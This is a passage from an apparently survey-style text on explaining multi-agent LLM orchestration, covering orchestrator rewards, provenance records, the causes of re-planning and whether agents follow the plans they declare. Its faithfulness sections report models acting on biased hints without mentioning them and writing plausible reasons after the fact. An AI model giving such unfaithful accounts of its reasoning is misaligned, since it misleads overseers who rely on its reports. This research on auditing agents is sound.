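Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, and S_sub,i(t) is the number sub-agent *i* takes. In a simplified battery run without mistakes, one sub-agent looks up three prices while another looks up three cycle lives, and a third then does the calculation in one step. If the orchestrator takes one step per stage, the total is (1 + 3) + (1 + 1) = 6. If the orchestrator instead gives each battery to a separate sub-agent, each looks up only two figures, and the total is (1 + 2) + (1 + 1) = 5. Adding up every agent's steps gives nine in both cases.

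The training tasks also favoured parallel work, although the prompts never told the model to work that way. Many tasks required searching numerous independent sources or following several separate lines of reasoning, and were hard to finish within the limits one step at a time. During training, accuracy and the degree of parallelism rose together. On broad searches, the team reports that the swarm ran up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, while its F1 score, which combines completeness and accuracy, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. These figures and those for the swarm's maximum size come from the company itself, and the survey treats them as reported rather than independently reproduced.

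An orchestrator that runs many sub-agents in parallel does not necessarily divide the goal well. Gao and colleagues measured how many sub-agents each orchestrator ran at once on average, and how much time this saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Qwen 3.5 also ran far more sub-agents at once than most of the other models, so Kimi's heavy parallelism is not enough to show that its reward was the cause.

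Ruan and colleagues trained AOrchestra's orchestrator without a reward of this kind. In one version, they fine-tuned it to imitate expert runs, which raised its score on GAIA by 11.5 percentage points. In another, they left the model unchanged and had a second model read the records of earlier runs, including their results and costs, and propose edits to the orchestrator's prompt. This raised the score by 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5 per cent. An investigator can compare an edited prompt with the previous one, but fine-tuning spreads the experts' influence across the model's weights, where no line of text corresponds to it.

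### Rewards for individual decisions

Most training of this type scores a whole run, which gives little information about any one split. Liu and colleagues tried to score the orchestrator's individual decisions. During training, they return to a point in a recorded run, keep everything before it, and have the orchestrator write a different milestone or plan. They then compare the alternatives by running several continuations from the same history. Unlike the branches in tree of thoughts, these continuations are used only during training.

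Each decision receives three rewards. The first, for performance, starts from *n* continuations of which *k* succeeded:

R_perf = P(ψ₁ > ψ₀), where ψ₁ ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) and ψ₀ ~ Beta(1, n + 1)

The two Beta distributions describe what is known about a success rate after *n* attempts, with *k* successes for ψ₁ and none for ψ₀. The reward is the probability that the decision is better than one that failed in all *n* attempts. With no successes it is 0.5. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, while two in four gives 0.92, even though only half of the attempts succeeded. A high reward is good evidence that the decision can work, but it doesn't show that the decision was the best available.

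The cost reward takes the average cost of the decision's alternatives, subtracts the cost of what followed the decision, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the alternatives' costs. The completeness reward is 1 if the output has the required form and the plan can run, and 0 otherwise. For example, the plan must name agents that exist and have no circular dependencies among its sub-tasks. After training with a weighted combination of the three rewards, the system scored 0.7 to 3.8 points above the strongest competing method across seven benchmarks.

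Completeness has a narrow meaning here, so the orchestrator's final plan in the battery run, to compare only the purchase prices, could get full marks because every part of it would run. Kimi K2.5's completion term may have a similar limitation. If a sub-agent only has to return a result to finish its sub-task, the reader that opened the wrong datasheet would count as having finished.

### What a reward explains about one split

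A reward can explain a tendency in how a model divides tasks. If Kimi K2.5 divides a question among five sub-agents where another model would use one, its training is a plausible reason, and the Kimi Team could test this by giving the same question to a version from before the training. But the reward cannot explain why the orchestrator chose a particular split when others would have earned the same score. For example, dividing the battery question by quantity and dividing it by battery both fit within a limit of six critical steps, and if both lead to Y, they earn the same performance reward.

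Use also differs from training in that nobody computes a reward when a user asks about batteries. The trained model responds to the text in its context, and it may fall back on a workflow learned in training even when its instructions describe another. The scores in E³-ORCH come closest to explaining a single decision because they compare alternatives from the same history. They can show that one plan led to more successes than another on a training task, but not why the orchestrator wrote the plan. To get such scores for a new question, someone would have to run the alternatives.

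Even during training, a single run provides little information about the decision to create a sub-agent. If an orchestrator creates three sub-agents and succeeds, that run does not show whether two would have been enough. The survey of orchestration traces calls these decisions non-identifiable and makes this one of its two organising observations, though it gives no formal proof.

### Standards for recording authorship

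Zhu and colleagues argue that current interpretability lacks system-level provenance. Standards for recording provenance exist, although not all were designed for AI agents. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes how data came about using three kinds of object. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. Named relations connect these objects. For example, an activity *used* one entity, and another entity *wasGeneratedBy* that activity and *wasAttributedTo* an agent.

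*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended this vocabulary to AI agents. It added a type of activity for a single model call, linked to the prompt, the response, and a description of the model and its settings. A programmer adds a short marker to each tool's code and wraps the model in a recording layer, and the harness saves these objects as the system runs. The researchers intended it for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, a simulation scores the possible control settings and an agent chooses among them. The agent considers its earlier choices, so a mistake can carry over into later layers. The links let an engineer trace a bad setting back to the prompt and data behind it. The evaluation was preliminary because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

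PROV remains the starting point for newer work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent provenance, sorts the relations that an agent record needs by how well PROV covers them. PROV's relations for using, generating and deriving apply unchanged. PROV can express dependence, triggering, invalidation and updating, but only in a weaker sense than agents require. It has no direct way to express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because establishing this requires comparing the content of the two.

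Many developers will first meet a different standard, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with a link to the operation that started it. In late April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defined spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and running a tool, but none for planning. Earlier that month, a contributor, Krishnachaitanyakc (2026), had proposed one in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, arguing that planning has its own duration, errors and place in the hierarchy of operations. The proposal added a "plan" operation but no new fields to describe what a plan contains.

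The conventions have since moved to a separate repository. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, they now include planning as an operation but are still in development. Greptime (2026), another vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in each of five successive releases, one of which renamed the field for the company that provides the model. Anyone who compares logs from different months may first have to convert them to the same version of the conventions.

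Spans record which operations ran inside others, while PROV links record where data came from. In the battery run, nested spans would show that the datasheet reader ran inside B's operation, which is enough to identify B's further division of the task. They would not show that the number in C's calculation came from that reader, because C ran in another branch. Tracing the number requires a record of how data moved between operations, such as PROV links.

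### A record of the battery run

The table below is an invented record of the first five steps of the battery run, using PROV's relations. Each item is an entity, and each numbered call or tool run is an activity. The last column lists what each activity used. The table omits A's searches and the warranty reader's work for brevity.

| Step | Item | Generated by | Attributed to | Inputs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
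| Start | Question about the batteries | (none) | User | (none) |
| 1 | Sub-task 1: find the prices | Call 1 | Orchestrator | Question, orchestrator's prompt |
| 1 | Sub-task 2: find the cycle lives | Call 1 | Orchestrator | Question, orchestrator's prompt |
| 1 | Sub-task 3: calculate the costs | Call 1 | Orchestrator | Question, orchestrator's prompt |
| 2 | Report of the three prices | Call 2 | A | Sub-task 1, price pages |
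| 3 | Sub-task 2a: read the datasheets | Call 3 | B | Sub-task 2, B's prompt |
| 3 | Sub-task 2b: read the warranties | Call 3 | B | Sub-task 2, B's prompt |
| 4 | Request for a datasheet | Call 4 | Datasheet reader | Sub-task 2a |
| 4 | Datasheet of the standby battery | Tool run 1 | Manufacturer | Request for a datasheet |
| 4 | Report: Y lasts 200 cycles | Call 5 | Datasheet reader | Sub-task 2a, standby datasheet |
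| 5 | Report: Y lasts 200 cycles | Call 6 | B | Both readers' reports |

The "attributed to" field identifies the author of each sub-task. The orchestrator wrote 1, 2 and 3, and B wrote 2a and 2b. The "generated by" field identifies the call that produced each sub-task, so an investigator can find the full prompt and response. The inputs show that 2a and 2b came from sub-task 2, so the two divisions form a single hierarchy. An investigator can also use the inputs to recover what B left out of its report, by tracing the figure of 200 cycles from call 6 to call 5 and then to the standby battery's datasheet.

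A component's name is not enough to establish who decomposed the goal. In Santos's system, the same field would also contain "orchestrator", although the orchestrator there is code and Santos wrote the division. To distinguish the two cases, a record needs at least the component's type and the version of its code. The PROV-AGENT data model can include version information, but the implementation that Souza and colleagues describe stores only an agent's identifier and name.

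The inputs column shows what a call received, but a model can ignore much of its input. If the orchestrator's prompt contained a sample plan that divided products by quantity, the developer may have suggested the split into prices and cycle lives, or the orchestrator might have chosen it anyway. The stored prompt can't show which happened, so an investigator would have to remove the sample plan and run the call again, preferably many times.

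The record has no field for why the orchestrator divided the question by quantity instead of by battery, or for alternatives that the model never wrote down. At most, it reflects the influence of training through the model's name and version, which might lead to a published account of its rewards. The record also contains no warning that the datasheet belonged to the wrong battery. That would require the "supports" or "contradicts" relation, and a person or program to compare the model number on the sheet with the one in the question.

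Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a smaller record for auditors, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of tools, hashes of the evidence, and information on policy and fairness. A hash is a short code computed from a file, so an auditor could use it to confirm exactly which datasheet the reader opened. The plan summary would be less helpful for finding out who wrote each sub-task, unless it kept B's sub-tasks separate from the orchestrator's. Raza and colleagues leave tests with real systems to future work.

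### What developers asked for

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems about how they diagnose failures. The interviewees were a startup founder, two product developers and five doctoral students, and each interview lasted about 90 minutes. All eight found it mentally taxing to work out from the logs what a system had done. Several took notes and reorganised the information, and two reconstructed the plan's structure by hand. One developer often had to infer whether the agents had carried out the planned actions, because the log did not record how the actions were connected to the plan.

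The researchers derived four requirements from the interviews. Developers needed summaries at several levels of detail, because they sometimes wanted an overview of all the plans and sometimes the operations within one. They needed the tool to group related behaviour even when it was far apart in the log. One participant gave the example of several agents analysing a CT scan report, where a later action might make up for an earlier failure. They wanted the information in a clear structure instead of a long conversation. They also wanted the tool to show what was only implicit in the log, including which behaviour contributed to each step, and when and why the system revised a step after a failure.

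A provenance record could meet part of this demand. The inputs column in the battery table connects each action to its sub-task, the link developers were reconstructing by hand. Reasons are harder to supply. Sheng and colleagues built a tool that asks the agents for their reasons, using prompts adapted from Magentic-One, and displays the answers beside each change of plan. Twelve developers diagnosed failed runs with the tool and with a plain chronological log. With the tool, they identified more potential errors and reported less mental effort. But the study tested whether the display helped developers, and an orchestrator's stated reason for revising a plan can be useful even if it isn't the real reason.

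## Why was a sub-task re-planned?

An investigator who asks why a system re-planned may want to know the rule, the judgement or the earlier event behind the change. The rule is the condition in the harness that triggered re-planning, such as a limit on stalled rounds. The judgement is the finding that met this condition, such as an orchestrator's conclusion that the team was making no progress. The earlier event is what led to that judgement, such as a sub-agent opening the wrong document. All three answers can be correct for the same run, but each needs different evidence.

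### Magentic-One's stall counter

In Magentic-One, the orchestrator revises its plan when a counter passes a limit. The counter goes up when the orchestrator's model, answering two of the five progress questions, judges that the team is repeating itself or not making progress. Until the count passes the limit, the orchestrator keeps assigning work under the current plan. Before revising the plan, it considers what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what it might do differently.

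Fourney and colleagues intended the counter to give the agents a limited chance to recover from small errors, which is why the system tolerates a bad round or two before it changes the plan. In their experiments, the inner loop continued while the count was 2 or less, so a third stall would trigger a re-plan. The invented battery system re-plans as soon as the count reaches 2. Both systems have a limit of 2 but re-plan at different counts, so an investigator needs to know the exact comparison in the code as well as the limit.

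The stall limit is easy to record because Microsoft's source code for Magentic-One's team stores it in a configuration field called max_stalls. How the system counts stalls also matters. Microsoft's Agent Framework, which offers the same two-loop design, limits consecutive stalls, according to its documentation. If a team stalls, makes progress and stalls again, the count of consecutive stalls is 1, while a count of all stalls is 2. The framework can also limit the number of plan resets, which may explain why a system stopped re-planning, and it can ask a person to review the plan.

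### Three answers for step 9

At step 9 of the battery run, the orchestrator dropped the comparison of costs per kilowatt-hour and wrote a plan to compare purchase prices.

| Answer | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The stall count reached the limit of 2 | The counter's value and the harness code |
| Judgement | The orchestrator twice found that the team was not making progress | The progress ledger, and some account of why the model gave these verdicts |
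| Earlier event | The datasheet reader opened the wrong sheet at step 4 | The trace, and a reason to think the verdicts would have differed without this mistake |

The harness can log the rule automatically, since it only has to record the count, the limit and the time. The entry explains why the system re-planned at step 9 and not at step 7, when the count was still 1. But it doesn't identify the problem, because the same entry would appear if a website had been down or if two agents had kept asking each other the same question.

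The progress ledger records the orchestrator's verdicts but not necessarily the reasons for them. The verdict at step 7 followed an implausible cost, and the verdict at step 9 followed a repeated result. The orchestrator may have noticed each problem in turn, but it may also have answered "no" for another reason, such as the length of the conversation. Even a reason stated alongside a verdict might not be the real one.

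The verdict can also be wrong. An orchestrator might mistake a slow but useful search for a stall, or treat a bad result as progress. If it had accepted C's figure of $2.50 for battery Y, the counter would have stayed at zero and the system would have chosen Z, the cheaper of the other two. Some evidence suggests that orchestrators are often the weak point. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined failures in four types of multi-agent system, including research and coding systems. It attributed 32.4 per cent of the failures to the agents that carried out the sub-tasks, and a substantial majority to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's share covers every kind of orchestrator error, so it does not show how often a verdict about progress is wrong.

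An investigator who names the earlier event as the reason for the re-plan is making a causal claim. The trace connects the wrong datasheet to C's implausible result. But the claim also depends on a prediction that the orchestrator would have recorded progress if it had seen the correct figure of $0.14. Testing that prediction requires re-running the system from step 4 with the correct datasheet.

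Other earlier events may qualify too. If B had included its source, the orchestrator might have spotted the wrong model number. If the orchestrator had asked B to check the cycle life at step 7, instead of asking C to repeat a correct calculation, the second stall might not have happened. The wrong datasheet is the most useful answer for someone fixing the reader, but the instruction at step 7 is more useful for someone improving the orchestrator.

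None of these answers fully explains the new plan. The orchestrator wrote it after reviewing what had gone wrong, and the model that did the review may not be the one that recorded the stalls. In one configuration of Magentic-One, Fourney and colleagues ran the orchestrator's outer loop on OpenAI's o1-preview and its inner loop on GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore recorded the stalls, while o1-preview reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote the new plan. A log that attributes both steps to "orchestrator" would not show that two models were involved.

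### A search that backtracks

In a tree of thoughts, re-planning usually means abandoning a poorly rated branch and trying another. The invented example below applies depth-first search to the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The scorer rates each state from 1 to 10, and the program drops any state that scores 3 or less.

| Row | Equations so far | Numbers left | Score | Program's next action |
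|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 8 | Continues from this state |
| 2 | 13 − 9 = 4, 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | 1 | Drops it |
| 3 | 13 − 9 = 4, 10 + 4 = 14 | 4, 14 | 2 | Drops it |
| 4 | 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | 3 | Drops it and returns to the start |
| 5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 6 | Continues from this state |
| 6 | 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | 9 | Continues and finds 4 × 6 = 24 |

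The program left its first branch only because none of the three continuations scored above 3. Anyone with the scores and the threshold can verify this and see that a threshold of 2 would have kept the search on that branch.

However, the scores do not come with reasons. Rows 4 and 6 leave the same two numbers, which multiply to 24, yet the scorer gave one state 3 and the other 9. The order of the equations may have influenced the model, or the difference may have been due to chance. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a setting that makes its output vary between calls. They had it rate each candidate three times, which reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

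Yao and colleagues found this kind of persistent mistake in their crossword experiment. For each unfilled clue, the program prompted the model to assess whether any word could still fit the letters already in place. If the model labelled any clue impossible, the program abandoned the branch. The model sometimes labelled a clue impossible even when the puzzle was correctly solved, possibly because it did not recognise rare words. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

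When the researchers switched off these cuts, the share of correct words fell from 60 to 41.5 per cent, so the scorer was useful overall. But the search without cuts also came across the correct solution in 4 of the 20 puzzles, including three that the normal search could not solve within its 100 steps. The scorer must therefore have been wrong in at least some cases.

Researchers who build conventional planning software face a similar difficulty, because their programs often choose between actions using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how close each option comes to the goal. In slides on explainable planning, Magazzeni (2019) gave "because the heuristic evaluation was better" as an example of a quick and useless answer to why a planner did not do something else. Repeating a language model's score of 3 is no more informative, unless the investigator can connect the score to something about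 the state, as Yao and colleagues could with "agend".

### Re-planning from outside the task

A system can also re-plan for reasons unrelated to the agents' progress. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) studied systems that respond to a continuous stream of business events, such as equipment alerts and user requests. A component called the Task Manager keeps waiting tasks in order of priority and can interrupt a running task to start another.

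In one of the designs they tested, a planner writes a graph of sub-tasks and an executor sends them to agents. Three triggers can start a review of the plan:

- CHECKPOINT: the task has used up its current budget of agent calls.
- INTERRUPT: a model has examined an agent's output and found a failure that requires a change of plan.
- RESUME: the task has returned after a suspension.

Only INTERRUPT depends on a model's judgment of the work. CHECKPOINT is triggered by a count of agent calls. Before the review begins, the Task Manager checks for more urgent tasks. If it finds one, it suspends the current task, which later returns with the RESUME trigger. During a review, the system first decides whether the plan needs to change and, if so, whether the task needs different agents. If the current agents are enough, it edits the graph and keeps the completed work. Otherwise, it searches for new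 agents and writes a new plan.

Suppose the battery question ran on this system and an alert about a factory fault arrived while B was reading datasheets. At the next checkpoint, the Task Manager might suspend the battery question, and the system might revise the plan when work resumed. A's, B's and C's reasoning would not explain the interruption, because an unrelated alert and a priority rule caused it. An investigator would need the Task Manager's log to find the cause.

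The Task Manager can also merge a new event into a task that is already running. If the user sent another message setting a budget of $5,500, the system could add it to the battery task and drop battery Z from the plan. The cause of the re-planning would again be external, but this time it would appear in the context of a later model call.

Even when an external event triggers re-planning, the decision may depend on a model's judgement. Events arrive at the Task Manager without priorities, and a language model rates each one as low, medium or high. A scoring rule then combines this rating with the task's age and how much of it is complete. The rule explains why the factory alert went ahead of the battery question, but not why the model rated the alert as urgent.

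Dhanyamraju and colleagues tested the Task Manager in a simulation with artificial agents and found that it cut the time high-priority tasks spent waiting by 14 to 75 per cent. This gives businesses a reason to allow interruptions, which makes it more important to record them so that people can later explain why a plan changed.

### Recording the difference between two plans

If a system keeps both the old plan and the new one, an investigator can at least see what changed. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that does this for research projects by groups of agents. The system divides each project into phases and each phase into a graph of sub-tasks. An audit then gives every sub-task a score, a list of issues and a signal, such as a pass or a request to re-plan.

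In the demonstration, eight agents built a benchmark for AI assistants and wrote a paper about it. They began the experiment phase by collecting earlier runs of several agent frameworks and records of the software adapters that connected those frameworks to the test. The audit agent found problems with the adapters' provenance and too little local evidence, so it gave the sub-task a score of 0. This failure produced a checkpoint and a request to re-plan. Clarus repaired the phase and stored the difference between the first and second versions of its graph.

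The record clearly shows which sub-task failed, which audit result led to the repair, and which sub-tasks changed. An investigator who also checks the settings can determine who approved the new plan. Guo and colleagues label the record a human checkpoint, but the system accepted the recommended repair automatically because someone had chosen, before the project began, to let it decide at checkpoints.

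The stored difference doesn't show whether the audit was right, or why the system chose this repair over another. Clarus supports several kinds of audit, some of which are easier for others to check. One applies fixed rules, for example that an output must not be empty and must refer to its evidence. Another uses a language model to assess quality, so the explanation depends on an opaque judgement. Guo and colleagues present the project as an illustration, not a full evaluation, so it is also unclear whether the repaired plan led to better research.

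A stored difference between the old and new plans would still have been useful in the battery run. It would have shown that the orchestrator kept the search for prices, removed the search for cycle lives, and replaced the calculation with a price comparison. The user had asked for the cost per kilowatt-hour, which nobody can calculate without the cycle lives, so a reader could have rejected the new plan immediately without knowing why the orchestrator wrote it.

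### How symbolic planners explain re-planning

AI researchers studied planning long before language models existed. A symbolic planner works from a formal model of the world, in which a state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. The planner searches for a series of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

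*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that an explainable planner should be able to answer. One is "Why do I need to replan at this point?", which the paper interprets as a request to identify the condition the plan relied on that no longer holds. Another asks why re-planning is not necessary when something unexpected has happened.

To answer the first of these questions, they suggested a technique called a filter. When the planner finishes a plan π, a program collects the fixed facts on which its actions depend:

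F = S ∩ ⋃ₐ∈π pre(a)

Here S is the set of facts that the planner expects to stay the same, and pre(a) is the set of preconditions of action *a*. The filter F contains every fact in S that is a precondition of some action in the plan. If a new observation contradicts a fact in F, the program notifies the planner.

Fox and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission. At time 215, while inspecting one point, the vehicle observed that two other waypoints were not connected, although its map showed that they were. The plan required it to travel between them at time 401. Because this connection was in the filter, the system re-planned 186 time units before the vehicle would have needed the route. The explanation included both the changed fact and the later action it made impossible.

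The rule, the judgement and the earlier event are all explicit here. The rule is to re-plan when an observation contradicts the filter. The judgement is a comparison of facts that anyone can repeat, rather than a model's verdict. The earlier event is the observation at time 215, which the precondition connects to the action at time 401. The observation could still be wrong, for instance if a sensor failed. The system would then have re-planned unnecessarily, but the reason would be clear.

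The filter also helps explain why a system did not re-plan. If two waypoints lose their connection but no action in the plan uses it, the plan remains valid. Delays are harder to handle, because an action that takes too long may disrupt the timing of later ones without contradicting any fixed fact. Fox and colleagues pointed to separate methods for reasoning about time.

A symbolic plan also lets people trace causal links, in which one action produces a fact that a later action needs. Without these links, the reason for an action may be far from obvious. In an electricity network that Fox and colleagues describe, the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to meet peak demand in the evening, when the network would be too heavily loaded to make the change.

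Magentic-One's plan is text that serves as a hint, so none of these checks can run on it directly. The battery plan might read "B finds the cycle lives, then C calculates the costs" without stating that each cycle life must come from the datasheet of the battery in question. A program therefore can't look up which later step a bad datasheet would invalidate, and the orchestrator has to judge this itself. The advantage is that nobody has to write a formal model of batteries, datasheets and prices before the system can start.

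A graph of sub-tasks, like those in Clarus, preserves some of the information that free text loses. In the battery run, however, the arrow from B to C would not record the requirements B's output had to meet. B did return a cycle life for Y, so a program that checked only whether B had returned a result would have let C continue.

Even a symbolic planner might have missed the mistake. If the calculation had the precondition "the cycle life of Y is known", the figure of 200 would have satisfied it, and the planner would not have re-planned. It would have needed a stricter condition, such as "the model number on the source matches Y", to re-plan at step 4 and explain exactly why. Explicit preconditions make re-planning easy to explain, but only for problems that someone anticipated.

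*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the two approaches. Language models translate between the user and a symbolic planner, and the planner's algorithms compute the explanation. In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The planner looks for the smallest sets of goals that conflict, and for the smallest sets whose removal would make the rest possible. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, the planner calculates that the match would have to be dropped, and a language model puts this into ordinary words. The explanation does not depend on the language model's reasoning about the schedule, but if the parent's question is mistranslated, the planner could correctly answer a question the parent did not ask.

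### Why this plan and not another?

People who ask why a system re-planned often have an alternative in mind. In the battery run, a user would probably want to know why the orchestrator compared purchase prices instead of checking the datasheet for Y again. Researchers call "why A rather than B?" questions contrastive.

Fox and colleagues propose answering such questions by experiment. The system follows the original plan up to the disputed point, takes the action the user preferred, and plans again from there. The planner may undo the user's action, return to the original plan a few steps later, find a different route, or fail to find any plan. If both options lead to valid plans, the system can compare their total costs. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues treat this as a repeated process in which each question produces a hypothetical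 planning problem with an extra restriction.

Fox and colleagues examined a plan for two robotic rovers. The plan sent Rover0 to collect a rock sample and took 53 time units. To find out why Rover1 did not collect it, they removed Rover0's action from the available choices and ran the planner again. The new plan took 63 time units, so one answer was that the alternative was slower.

They were not fully satisfied with this, because Rover1 now did everything and it was unclear why. When they required Rover0 to act as well, the planner added a pointless journey. When they required Rover0 to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, the planner could not find a plan. In the formal model, Rover0 could not reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 carried a suitable camera for the photograph, so the rock sample was the only useful job for Rover0. They needed several contrastive questions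 to get from a difference in duration to an explanation that a person could understand.

An investigator could apply the same procedure to the battery system by restoring the state at step 9, replacing the new plan with an instruction to check Y's datasheet, and letting the agents continue. If the reader then opened the correct sheet, the system would arrive at $0.14 and choose Y. The investigator would need several runs, because the same models may act differently each time and the orchestrator might return to comparing prices after a few rounds. The investigator would also have to choose a measure for comparing the two plans, since checking the datasheet gives a better answer but comparing prices probably needs fewer model calls.

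For the rovers, comparing the plans explains much of the choice, because the planner searched for a plan that satisfied its formal model and the investigators used the same model to test the alternatives. The same comparison would explain much less about the orchestrator's choice in the battery run, because the orchestrator may never have considered checking the datasheet and had no fixed measure for ranking the two plans.

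## Do the plans and thoughts that agents write drive what they do?

When the orchestrator in the battery run switched to comparing purchase prices, it may have written a reason for the new plan, such as "the cycle lives look unreliable". A stated reason or plan is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the behaviour. The orchestrator's reason would be faithful if doubts about the cycle lives led it to drop those figures, but unfaithful if the model tends to simplify any task after a setback and then writes a plausible reason for the simpler plan.

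Nobody can tell which of these happened just by reading the reason. Researchers use three kinds of test, applied here to the battery run.

| Test | Question | Application to the battery run |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Does the behaviour match the text? | Check whether the agents compared only prices after the orchestrator wrote the new plan |
| Editing | Does the behaviour change if someone changes the text? | Replace the reason with "the cycle lives look reliable" and let the orchestrator finish its plan |
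| Timing | Did the model settle on the decision before it wrote the reason? | Interrupt the orchestrator's reasoning at several points and make it choose a plan at once |

The tests can disagree about whether a plan drives behavior. If an agent was trained to run software tests after editing code, its actions will match a plan that asks for this, but it might do the same without the plan. A model might also choose an action, write a justification afterwards, and pass it to another agent that acts on it. The justification would then influence the second agent without explaining the first model's choice.

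Researchers have run most of these tests on single agents, so the results apply only indirectly to orchestrators and sub-agents.

### Early doubts about written reasoning

Some of the doubts come from work on chain of thought in ordinary question answering, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and the answers often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models acted on a biased hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In the battery example, if a user added "I suspect it's X", the model might choose X and justify the choice entirely by its price.

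*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* attributes this to training, which judges a chain of thought by its final answer. A model can therefore succeed without using the reasoning it wrote down. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), chains of thought probably also leave out much of what happens inside a model, so even a chain with no false statements may omit the belief or goal that mattered most.

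Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, raised similar doubts about ReAct. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet. The standard ReAct prompt contains two solved examples of the kind of task the agent must do, with thoughts written between the actions. The researchers changed the examples and measured how often the agent succeeded. In one version they gathered all the thoughts at the start. In another they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task. In a third they kept the thoughts but used examples of a different kind of task.

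| Model | Original examples | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Different kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's success depended on how closely the examples resembled the task, not on the content of the thoughts or their position between the actions. The last column strongly supports the point about resemblance. The placebo results support the claim about content for the GPT models, but Claude 3 Opus dropped from 34 successes to 18, though it was tested on only 60 games.

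The experiment also changed only the thoughts in the examples, not those that each model wrote before acting during the game. The results therefore show what a prompt needed to contain in 2024, but provide little evidence about whether an agent's own thoughts drove its actions. The weaker models often could not act on what they wrote. In 40 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 Instruct followed a thought with an action that the game did not allow.

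### From single thoughts to whole plans

An agent's next action usually matches its latest thought. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) examined 120 runs from three agents that repair software and labelled how each thought related to the action that followed. The two conflicted in only 1.4 to 3.7 per cent of steps, depending on the agent.

These conflicts can harm a run. One agent had found a plausible fix by its fifth step and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead, and the confusion prolonged the run to step 38. This agent had a conflict in 12 of 30 failed runs and 1 of 10 successful runs. But the failed runs were also nearly twice as long on average, so there were more chances for a conflict to occur. The low overall rate of conflicts is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model could decide on an action and then write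 a thought to fit it.

A plan has to guide many actions, and agents follow whole plans much less often. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose a type of plan and write it out before starting. The options were a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a hierarchy in which an orchestrator gives sub-goals to workers, and a search that tries several plans and keeps the most promising run. The researchers then gave the plan to an ordinary ReAct loop, which had no way to enforce it. A program checked whether the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

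On SWE-bench Verified, the agents preserved the plan in 12 to 25 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The figures were 22 to 27 per cent on ALFWorld, and 28 to 45 and 42 to 68 per cent on two sets of web-browsing tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for three of these benchmarks, which leaves out the lowest SWE-bench results.)

The rate was lowest for long plans. With Qwen3.6 on WebArena, it fell from 59 per cent for plans of four or five steps to 5 per cent for plans of more than ten. Part of this fall comes from the strict criterion, under which one missed step counts as failure. An agent that gets each step right 89 per cent of the time would preserve about 59 per cent of the shorter plans, but only 25 per cent of plans with 12 steps. The observed 5 per cent is lower still, which suggests that the agents also became less reliable at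 each step as their plans grew.

In another condition, Oota and colleagues used a different program for each type of plan, so that code enforced the plan's structure. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Following the plan may not account for the whole gain, because the best type of plan on ALFWorld was search, which benefits from having several attempts to choose from.

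When a system enforces a plan, the plan is a reliable guide to the order of the work, but it provides no evidence about why the model chose it. The models also chose rather badly, since for every combination of model and benchmark, always using the best single type of plan would have worked better than letting the model decide.

### Plans that compete with training

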